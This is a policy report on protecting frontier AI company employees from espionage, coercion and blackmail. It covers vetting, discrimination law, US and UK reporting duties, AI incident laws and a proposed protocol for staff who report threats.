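Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-partisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His concern is reasonable, since a spy who read the assessment would learn what the company knows and perhaps how it found out.

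But the right to a copy also protects people from mistakes. Many Chinese people share the same name in Latin letters, so an investigator could easily attach one person's army career to another person's job application, and the candidate may be the only one who can spot the error.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, offers government help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could use this arrangement to give the company only a recommendation on access, keeping the sensitive information to itself. Congress could also override California's rules for a small set of sensitive jobs. Either change should come with a way to appeal. Without one, a researcher rejected on secret advice would have fewer rights than someone refused a government clearance, who generally receives written reasons, as far as security permits, and a chance to answer them.

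California also restricts employers' use of credit reports, but it exempts jobs with access to trade secrets. Companies can therefore check the debts of staff who have that access.

Discrimination law limits what a company may do with the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans most employers from treating people worse because of their national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act bans discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. Both laws make exceptions for certain government security requirements, but not for a company's own worry about spies. It is legally much safer to ask everyone who can move the weights about their foreign contacts than to ask only those with Chinese surnames.

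The government also enforces the citizenship rule against employers accused of favouring temporary visa holders over American workers. OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had done this for fewer than ten positions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case*. OpenAI said it disagreed with the findings.

### Should companies exclude foreign nationals?

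The case for strict screening by nationality is that even loyal foreign staff can be coerced. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the state can put pressure on relatives in China. An engineer who loves her job and dislikes the Chinese government could still give in. Interviews can't reliably predict who would, and a company cannot recover weights that someone has copied. Banning foreign nationals from the most sensitive jobs is crude, but the rule is easy to apply and hard for applicants to talk their way around.

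Jacob Coxon, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace, according to NDTV. The administration had considered going further and barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected, according to a report by The Information cited by Just Security.

Aerospace rules are looser than this comparison suggests, because they let permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum work on controlled technology. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it refused to hire refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025.

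A ban on foreign nationals would exclude many leading AI researchers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, so a ban would affect a smaller share. It would still remove many of the researchers who earned their first degree in China, who are about as numerous at American institutions as those who earned theirs in the United States.

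Researchers who are pushed out also take their knowledge with them. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his US security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States held him under partial house arrest for about five years, then let him leave for China, where he led missile development. Today China recruits foreign-trained scientists through programmes such as Qiming.

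Nationality is an imprecise test, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company has 5,000 employees, of whom 2,000 are foreign nationals and five are compromised. If foreign nationals are three times as likely as citizens to be compromised, on average about 3.3 of the five would be foreigners and 1.7 would be citizens. Dismissing every foreign national would remove nearly 600 honest employees for each compromised one, and a third of the compromised employees would remain. A foreign service would also adapt by recruiting more citizens. Ahmad Abouammo, who spied on Twitter users for Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen.

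A ban is easiest to defend if it covers only the 20 people who can move the weights, because the company could give the excluded researchers other work. Even then, the company would probably learn more from reviewing each person's ties than from checking their citizenship, since a naturalised citizen may have a mother in Shanghai and a Chinese national may have no close family left in China.

### What the China Initiative found

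The Justice Department tried something like a focus on one country from November 2018 to February 2022, when its China Initiative gave priority to economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. The initiative took over the case against Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer in China's Ministry of State Security, whom Belgian police had arrested before it began. Xu had arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk at a Chinese university as a first step towards getting the company's secrets. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

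Many other cases had little to do with spying. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, an MIT Technology Review investigation by Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao (2021), identified 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and a number of them accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs on grant forms. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by the time the investigation was published.

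Some of those prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. Matthew Olsen, who ended the initiative the next month, said he had seen no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias. He also said it had created a harmful perception that the Justice Department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

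The fear spread well beyond the people who were charged. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. University staff also differ from employees of AI companies, who expect more secrecy.

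Prosecution is far harsher than vetting, so the initiative is an imperfect guide. Its most relevant lesson for companies is that people who failed to declare ties to China were often not spying. A vetting team that treats an omission on a form as evidence of espionage will make the same mistake, and staff will learn to disclose as little as possible.

### The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic

On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told a court that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including some from China, to build and support its models. He argued that this increased the risk from adversaries if those employees obeyed China's National Intelligence Law, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono advierte sobre riesgos en Anthropic por empleados chinos* (2026). Other American AI companies employ foreigners too, but the Pentagon said their leaders' security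 assurances and record of responsible behaviour reduced the danger. Infobae reports no allegation that any employee had passed anything to China.

Michael made the argument during a larger dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. The designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael. In the passages set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he complains about Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and possible backdoors, but not about foreign staff.

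In court, Anthropic challenged the whole designation as retaliation for its public views. Its evidence on security included a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's own counterintelligence agency had granted after 18 months of vetting. The clearance is good evidence against the claim that the company as a whole is untrustworthy, but it only partly addresses the concern about foreign staff, because the vetting for a facility clearance covers a company's ownership and senior managers, not every engineer.

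Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the danger of infiltration was real but that people in the industry considered Anthropic the most rigorous company at detecting insider risks from foreign employees. His foundation filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

Courts have ruled differently on two separate designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government still relied on only one factor unique to the company, "trust". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged the other designation, made under a different law, before the appeals court in Washington. That court upheld the designation on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still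 open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Michael's argument gives little support to a general ban on foreign staff. He said companies with similar workforces were acceptable because the Pentagon trusted how they were run.

### What a flag means

As with monitoring software, most of the people that vetting flags will be honest. For example, a hypothetical company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are compromised. Its check catches 80 per cent of compromised people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, so it flags four compromised people and about 250 honest ones.

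| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest | 250 | 4,745 | 4,995 |
| Total | 254 | 4,746 | 5,000 |

The check flags about 254 people, of whom four are compromised. A flagged employee therefore has about a 1.6 per cent chance of being compromised, which is 16 times the company average. But if the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose 250 honest people and still employ one compromised person.

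The company should therefore respond to a flag by asking about the debt or foreign trip that raised it, which would probably settle most cases. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the 254 flagged people to about 16, of whom three would be compromised. In practice the mistakes are often related, and if both checks flag someone for having a brother in Beijing, the second flag adds no new information.

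Concentrating checks on sensitive jobs helps more. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 staff have sensitive access, and two of the five compromised people are among them because attackers have targeted that group. The same check would flag about 12 of the 200, and roughly one in seven of those flagged would be compromised. A company can review 12 people carefully and courteously, but it could hardly do so for 254.

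The company could move the person to other work on full pay during the review. It should reserve dismissal for proven misconduct, such as copying files or lying about a second job. If declaring a debt can end people's careers, they will hide their debts, and the next check will be less accurate.

### Pressure that begins after hiring

A check at hiring can only assess a person as they are at that time. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets in 1985, so even a perfect check in 1962 would have cleared him. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, three years before the first copying of files described in his indictment. Checks during employment can fail too, as Ames passed two polygraphs while spying.

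If each of 5,000 employees had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of coming under serious pressure, about 25 would face it within five years of being hired. In every case, the pressure would have begun after the company did its checks.

The US government used to reinvestigate holders of top secret clearances about every five years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for changes. A company could do something similar for staff in its top tier by repeating the questionnaire every year and whenever someone gains more access. It could also require these employees to report second jobs. That rule would have covered Ding's position at Rongshu, and Google could have acted if he had disclosed the job or been caught lying about it.

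Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest employees each year, and the errors are independent, about 23 per cent of them will be flagged at least once in five years. A company that permanently held flags against employees would therefore come to suspect many of its loyal long-serving staff.

Records searches can reveal an arrest or a bankruptcy, but they won't show that a stranger has phoned an employee and described where the employee's mother lives. The company will learn about a veiled threat like that only if the employee reports it.

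## Where are threats to AI staff reported today?

An employee who receives a threat will usually tell the company's security team first. Whether the US government then hears about it depends largely on security clearances. Companies approved to handle classified information, known as cleared contractors, must report certain approaches to the government, and employees with clearances have their own reporting duties. Reporting is mostly voluntary for the many staff at frontier AI companies who have no clearance.

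| Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractor | Possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at its sites | Nearest FBI field office | "Promptly", in writing |
| Cleared contractor | Suspicious contacts with cleared staff | The agency that supervises its security | No deadline in the rule |
| Employee with a clearance | Close foreign ties, contact with foreign intelligence, some blackmail attempts | Usually the employer's security officer | Beforehand, or as soon as possible |
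| Anyone else | No general duty | FBI or police, if they choose | No deadline |

### What a cleared company must report

A federal regulation, 32 CFR 117.8, sets the contractor's reporting duties. Under the July 2026 text in eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, a company may phone the FBI first about possible espionage, but it must follow up in writing even if the FBI shows no interest. It must also send a copy of the written report to the agency that supervises its security, which for most contractors is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department.

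A cleared company must tell the FBI about suspected spying at any of its locations, including offices where nobody handles classified material. A cleared AI company that found a hidden recorder in an ordinary meeting room and suspected spying would have to report it. OpenAI told the FBI about the device in its conference room, and agents arrested the suspect nine days after the discovery.

Suspicious contact reports cover less. A company must file one when someone seeks classified information illegally, tries to draw information out of an employee with a clearance, or makes contact in a way that suggests a foreign intelligence service is targeting that employee. It must also report attempts to enter the cleared site without permission. If a stranger took an uncleared researcher to dinner and asked how the company trains its models, the company probably wouldn't have to report it, even if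 it suspected the stranger was a spy, because the researcher has no clearance and the restaurant is not a company location.

The regulation sets no deadline in hours or days for either kind of report. It is stricter about cyber incidents on classified systems. Certain defence contractors must report these "immediately", describe the method used and hand over a sample of any malicious software they have isolated.

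Asking for help can also put an employee's clearance at risk. The company must report adverse information about cleared staff, although it may not report rumour or innuendo. If an engineer tells the security team that someone is blackmailing him over gambling debts, his employer may have to report the debts, even if he resigns. Since *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 appeals court case, courts have protected companies from defamation claims over reports that the government requires. The regulation does not similarly protect the engineer's job.

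### What clearance holders must report themselves

Employees' personal reporting duties come from Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), a companion to the clearance-granting directive described earlier. The Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent (2017), issued it for everyone who has access to classified information or holds a sensitive government position. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) added these duties to the regulation for contractors.

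Everyone covered by SEAD 3 must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. They don't have to report casual contact in public. They need approval for private trips abroad and must report any change to the itinerary within five business days of returning.

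These rules work less well when a spy pretends to be American. The woman who approached the Google engineer at the gym said she came from California. If he had held a clearance, the rule on foreign nationals would have given him no obvious reason to report her. He would have had to report her only once he suspected that she worked for a foreign service, which is much harder to judge than whether someone has a foreign passport.

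People with Secret or Top Secret access must also report attempts at "elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement", but only when someone is seeking classified information or other information that the law specifically forbids disclosing. Model weights are usually trade secrets rather than classified information, and the export control list doesn't name them. This duty may therefore not cover demands from a criminal for a commercial model's weights. If the criminal seems to work for a foreign intelligence service, the more general duty to report contact with such a service still applies.

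A report of attempted blackmail should give the dates, the names of those involved, the method of contact, any electronic address, the information sought and the matter's current status. People with Top Secret access must report much more about their private lives, including marriage, foreign property, a foreign flatmate who stays longer than 30 days and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

SEAD 3 also requires clearance holders to report cleared colleagues for behaviour such as excessive debt, alcohol abuse or an apparent mental health problem that might affect how they protect secrets. Someone under threat may well start drinking or borrowing money, so a colleague might report them to the security office before they report the threat themselves, and they would then look like a risk when they needed help.

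Employees can lose their clearance for failing to report or because of what they report. Reporting early and honestly is sensible in most cases, because it counts in their favor under SEAD 4. But a frightened employee can't know in advance how an official will weigh a particular affair or debt, and SEAD 3 doesn't guarantee that a truthful report will be safe.

### What the suspicious contact figures count

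DCSA received more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports in the 2025 fiscal year. From these it identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). Reports fell by nearly a third from about 32,000 the year before, while incidents rose by about 7 per cent from more than 2,700.

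Dividing incidents by reports gives about 13 incidents per 100 reports, up from about eight. The share of reports that turned out to be real may be different, because one incident can produce several reports. If a foreign company sent the same conference invitation to 30 engineers, DCSA might receive 30 reports about one incident. Neither ExecutiveGov nor Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026) explains how the agency treats duplicates.

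DCSA officials have also used other figures. DCSA's director, David Cattler, said in August 2025 that 3,000 to 4,000 of the previous year's 32,000 reports were serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Another official spoke of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 "credible reports of enemy activity" in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. The figures may differ because "serious", "credible" and "incident" mean different things, or because the officials were rounding loosely.

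The totals, like Google's honey-trap estimate, can't show whether the number of real approaches changed. Contractors may have become less diligent about reporting, or they may have stopped sending in worthless reports. In January 2026 DCSA started a campaign urging staff to file more reports. It came too late to explain the fall but could raise the next total.

The methods are more informative for AI companies than the totals. The most common in 2025 was what DCSA calls exploitation of experts, which includes offers of consulting work, requests for peer review and invitations to conferences. It accounted for 28 per cent of incidents, up from 21 per cent in the previous report. Email was the most common way to make contact, at 30 per cent, followed by academic CVs and web forms. AI researchers also receive many genuine messages of these kinds. But the figures come only from cleared companies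 and universities, so they don't show how often uncleared researchers receive such approaches.

### Voluntary reports to the FBI

American companies and employees outside the clearance system generally have no duty to tell the government about a suspected spy. They can report one through the FBI's website or phone line, or to a field office. Someone in immediate danger should call 911, because local police can arrive in minutes.

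A confidentiality agreement does not stop an employee from going to the FBI. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. But lying to a federal agent about something important is a crime. An employee who has already handed something over should talk to their own lawyer first, because the company's lawyer represents the company.

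The FBI's options for investigating a report depend on the information it has received. Under the attorney general's guidelines, agents can open an assessment to check a tip without firm evidence, which allows them to search records, interview people and watch someone in public. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that points to a possible crime or national security threat. A full investigation requires specific facts, and agents can seek a search warrant or a wiretap only at that stage. A report that a stranger at the gym seemed to know too much might lead to an assessment, while a saved message demanding model weights could justify a full investigation.

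Some tips are never acted on. On 5 January 2018 a woman phoned the FBI's national tip line to warn that Nikolas Cruz owned guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. Staff did not pass the information to the Miami field office, and 40 days later he murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI admitted it had not followed its own procedures. A company can reduce this risk by getting to know its local FBI field office in advance, including the staff whose job is to deal with private companies.

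Once an investigation begins, the company may lose some control over it. The company might want to dismiss a suspected spy the same day, while agents may want to leave the person in place to see whom the suspect contacts. Agents may also ask the employee who made the report to keep talking to the attacker, as the Tesla employee did when he met Egor Kriuchkov again. An employee can refuse such a request, and may have good reason to if the attacker knows where the employee's children go to school.

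In the Palantir case, the FBI arrested Igor D'iu 57 days after an employee made an emergency call about the car following her. That is quick for a case involving a foreign state, but a long time for an employee to worry about who else has her address. The public hears about the cases that end in an arrest, so those cases give too favourable a picture of how a typical report turns out.

The FBI often tells the person who made a report very little, because the information may be classified or could expose an investigation. The duty to warn people about threats to their lives is an exception. A company that reports a suspicious consultant may never learn whether its suspicion was correct, which makes it harder to train staff and may discourage the company from reporting again.

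Immigration status makes some employees reluctant to speak to federal agents. Victims of blackmail, extortion or stalking who suffer substantial abuse and help investigators can apply for a U visa, which lets them stay in the United States. But the government can grant only 10,000 U visas to victims each year, and applicants wait several years, so an engineer with 60 days to find a new sponsor couldn't rely on one.

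### Do AI incident laws cover a threatened employee?

Several new laws require AI companies to report incidents. Two versions of the same case show how far these laws cover threats to staff. In both, a stranger shows an engineer photographs of her parents' house and demands the weights of an unreleased model. In the first, she refuses and tells the security team. In the second, she copies the weights for him, and nobody is physically hurt.

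| Rule | She refuses | She copies the weights | Who receives a report, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Probably not covered | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
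| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Not covered | Covered | EU AI Office, within five days | Voluntary code, published in July 2025 |
| US rule on critical-infrastructure cyber incidents | Not covered | Probably covered | US cybersecurity agency (CISA), within 72 hours | Proposed in April 2024; no duty until a final rule takes effect |

California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The closest to this case is unauthorised access to, or theft of, a frontier model's weights, which counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Even if the stranger broke the engineer's arm to get her password, the incident would probably not count, because the injury would have led to the access, not resulted from it. The other three kinds concern catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer.

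A company must report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This would cover a kidnapping only if the kidnapping qualified as a critical safety incident. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangerous conduct or lawbreaking by the company. A blackmailed employee could use this channel, but the company may not have planned how to respond because the channel is meant for a different kind of report.

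New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. It has a shorter deadline but much the same gap.

The EU code is stricter about theft. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. The incident still has to involve the model, so the code doesn't require them to report a threat that an engineer resists. Signatories also agree to run background checks on people who can access unreleased weights and to provide training on insider threats. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce that duty in August 2026.

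The American cyber rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. CISA's proposed rule covers most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably apply to frontier AI companies. They would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, whether a hacker or an insider caused it. But the proposal expressly excludes extortion that only threatens to disrupt systems. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then aimed for May 2026, so companies need to check whether the duty has begun.

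The laws do not cover threats to employees because legislators wrote them to track harm from models and damage to computer systems. Leaving these threats out has some merit, since an office that handles earthquakes and wildfires is poorly placed to deal with a blackmailer, and sending an employee's name to four regulators would create four more places from which it could leak. But officials could receive every report these laws require and still not know that someone had threatened a dozen engineers in one month.

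### The partnerships promised in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, could have created a better channel. It required the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by 3 October. The partnerships are meant to protect the country's most advanced AI technology, and may include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and improving data-centre security.

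The memorandum does not mention threats to employees or say who should receive reports of them. Most companies would call the FBI about a spy. The FBI's director is among the memorandum's recipients, but the White House did not give the FBI a part in building these partnerships. A partnership could still help by giving the NSA a regular contact to warn at each company.

None of the four officials' agencies seems to have publicly announced a partnership of this kind by early December. They may have set some up in secret, as intelligence agencies often do. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes the closest public developments. The NSA planned to start a reorganisation in October that includes a centre for AI and should be fully working in January 2027. The CIA opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single contact point for industry, and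 it has dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. But the CIA is not one of the agencies the memorandum put in charge, and its new office exists to support the CIA's own missions.

### The new task forces

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026. Attorney General Todd Blanche had already set it up in a memo dated 13 October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026), so the New York Times articles about Jensen Huang did not prompt it.

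The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve advanced AI. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on it. When it asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this step in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to public safety.

National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the six functions in Blanche's memo. They include preventing overlap between investigations, recommending priorities and advising on legislation. None involves taking reports from companies or helping threatened staff. An employee would still call the FBI, and the task force might later help prosecutors notice that cases in San Francisco and New York involve the same foreign intelligence service.

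On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use advanced AI. Such guidance matters most to a company under investigation, so it would be an indirect way to protect staff.

The same day, officials from the administration's separate AI task force met six companies that had signed its voluntary accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments Reuters lists concern the behaviour of models, not the safety of the people who build them.

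These bodies came after the administration had reportedly disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brought cases and had local teams of prosecutors and investigators in about a dozen metropolitan areas, including San Jose, close to many AI companies. The White House replied by citing a rise in counterintelligence arrests, which suggests that the government still pursues spies. But the new task force coordinates from Washington, and a company in Silicon Valley may no longer have a local prosecutor who understands its technology.

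### Reporting in Britain

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Staff in Britain can report suspected spying to MI5, the domestic security service, through its website or by phone. Companies get advice from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which has been part of MI5 since its creation in 2023. MI5 therefore both investigates foreign spies and advises companies on how to resist them, whereas an American company may deal with the FBI, DCSA and the NSA.

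In Think Before You Link, its campaign against fake recruiters, the NPSA advises people to report a suspicious online profile to their employer's security manager and remove it from their contacts. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in 2023 that Chinese agents had secretly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. His figure covers approaches, not reports from staff, so it can't be compared with DCSA's.

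In the UK, as in the United States, the strict reporting duties apply to people and companies with security clearances. Defence contractors must report security incidents to the Ministry of Defence, and people with a clearance must tell their sponsor about significant changes in their lives. An AI company has no general duty to tell MI5 that a stranger has befriended a researcher who has no clearance.

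MI5 officers cannot arrest anyone, so an employee in danger needs the police. British police have a stronger duty to act than American police do under the *Castle Rock* decision described earlier. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable steps to protect a particular person when they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to that person's life. British police who learn of a credible plan to kill someone now warn that person.

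## What should a reporting protocol contain?

Under the rules described so far, most AI employees have no clear place to report a threat unless they hold a clearance or someone has already stolen something. A reporting protocol would settle in advance whom the employee calls, what happens to their access and pay, and who learns their name. No frontier AI company seems to have published one that covers threats to its staff.

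The outline below draws on clearance rules, aviation and bills before Congress. "New" marks a suggestion with no direct model in any of them.

| Part | Suggested rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An odd contact, a bribe, a threat or a demand already met | Clearance rules, extended to uncleared staff and trade secrets |
| Who may report | Staff, contractors, former staff and relatives | Aviation, which accepts reports from anyone |
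| Where | The company, an independent body or the FBI, with one case number | Independent body from aviation; the rest is new |
| Deadlines | Shorter as the danger grows | New, except for a 72-hour limit in a Senate bill |
| Information sent on | Names go only to people who need them in order to act | Aviation, adapted |
| Permitted use | Protecting people, checking systems and finding the attacker | Aviation, adapted |
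| Reply to the employee | A receipt, a named contact and a written decision on access | Receipt from aviation; the rest is new |

### Who reports what, and to whom

A reporting protocol should ask employees to report an odd contact if a colleague who met the same stranger would want to know about it. The employee doesn't need to work out whether the stranger is a spy. The protocol should also list the kinds of people staff never have to report talking to, such as journalists, lawyers, regulators, union organisers and members of Congress. An employee could still choose to report a journalist who offered money for documents, since a spy can pose as a journalist.

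Relatives should be able to use the phone line too, because an attacker may contact an engineer's parents first. Some employees will also have suspicions about their own bosses. In November 2026, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Someone who noticed a similar approach to the head of an AI company would need a way to report it without going through the chief executive's staff.

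Three reporting routes would be safer than a single intake point: the company's own 24-hour line, an independent body and the FBI. Some staff won't trust a single intake team, and it could be slow or have a spy in it. Its advantages are that it is easy to remember and, because it sees every report, can spot one fake recruiter writing to six people. With three routes, whoever answers first would give the case a number that the other two also use, so the employee doesn't have to start again with each. Frazier proposed a channel for companies' top officials, but a junior engineer or a cleaner may need it just as much.

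The deadlines for employees should be targets, because punishing someone for reporting late gives the attacker another secret to hold over them.

| What happened | Employee calls | Company acts | Government hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd contact | Within a week | Replies within five working days | Monthly summary without names |
| Bribe or request for secrets | Within a day | Reviews access the same day | FBI within 72 hours |
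| Threat | As soon as it is safe | Pauses access within an hour | FBI or police at once; affected customers the same day |
| Demand already met | As soon as it is safe | Pauses access at once and traces what left | FBI and affected customers at once |

Most people involved in a case don't need all the details. The FBI needs the messages, phone numbers and times. A government customer needs to know which system the employee could access and whether anyone has tampered with it, but not that a blackmailer has photographs of an affair. The payroll team needs to know only that the employee is on paid leave.

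The company should update the employee every week, even if nothing has changed, and provide a contact who answers at night. It can always explain its own decisions, even if the FBI cannot explain what it has found.

### A threat against a father abroad

Elena, a hypothetical engineer, installs updates to her company's model on a classified military network. She is a US citizen with a Top Secret clearance, and her father lives in the country where she was born. At 6:10 p.m. on a Monday, she receives a photograph of his front door, followed by a call. A man tells her to send him the next update by midnight on Wednesday, before she installs it, or the police will arrest her father. He warns her not to tell anyone.

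At 6:35 p.m. she calls the company's emergency line from a neighbour's phone, in case someone has hacked hers. The duty officer asks whether anyone is in immediate danger, when the deadline is and whether she has already given the man anything. She hasn't. The officer tells her to keep the messages, not to answer the man yet and not to mention classified details on an ordinary phone. The officer also gives her a case number and confirms that she will stay on full pay.

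By 7:20 p.m. the company has paused Elena's access to its systems, and its security officer has asked the military customer to do the same on the classified network. Her calendar shows a training course, so a colleague who worked for the attacker would notice nothing unusual. The pause also means that she cannot give in to the attacker later.

The company then phones an FBI agent whom its security team already knows. Because Elena has a clearance, existing rules also require the company to send a suspicious contact report to DCSA, and she has her own duty to report the approach. The company pays for her to have a separate lawyer, who joins her first conversation with the FBI at 9 p.m.

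At 9:30 p.m. the customer gets a fuller warning. Its security officer already knows Elena's name because he closed her account. The unit that uses the model hears only that updates must wait for a check.

Two reviewers spend the evening going through her logins, file transfers and approvals from the past 90 days. They also check the installed model against the original by comparing their hashes, short fingerprints that change if any of the weights do. At 1 a.m. they notice a large download from three weeks earlier. They check the team's work log and find that her manager had requested it for a test, so they don't have to wake anyone or treat her as a suspect.

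Helping her father is harder. If the police detain him, American officials have no right to visit him, because he is not a US citizen. A call from a stranger could also alert whoever is watching him. On Tuesday morning Elena asks a cousin to see him in person. The company offers to pay for him to travel to a third country, but it can't promise that the border police will let him leave.

On the FBI's advice, Elena tells the man on Wednesday that a fault has delayed the update. He calls twice more and then stops. Her father leaves the country on the ninth day, and nobody finds out who made the threat.

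Elena starts unclassified work on Thursday. On day 12 the company confirms in writing that it found no misuse and wants her back in her old job. The customer restores her access on day 26, and at first a second engineer approves each update. The government alone decides about her clearance and its own network, so the company could not have promised her a date. If the decision had taken six months, the company should have kept paying her.

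### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has half a century of experience with protected reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but United's warning to its own pilots had not reached TWA. *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, traces today's reporting system to this failure to share the warning. AI companies could have the same problem if a fake recruiter wrote to one engineer at each company.

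The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting programme in April 1975. An early form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But pilots had to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon arranged for the space agency NASA, which does not license pilots, to receive the reports instead.

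The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. NASA stamps the slip that identifies the reporter and returns it as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. It deletes details that could identify anyone in the report, then passes urgent hazards to the FAA. A federal regulation, quoted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, bars the FAA from using the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

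The FAA may still learn of a pilot's mistake in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. It can then record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The case does not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
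- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

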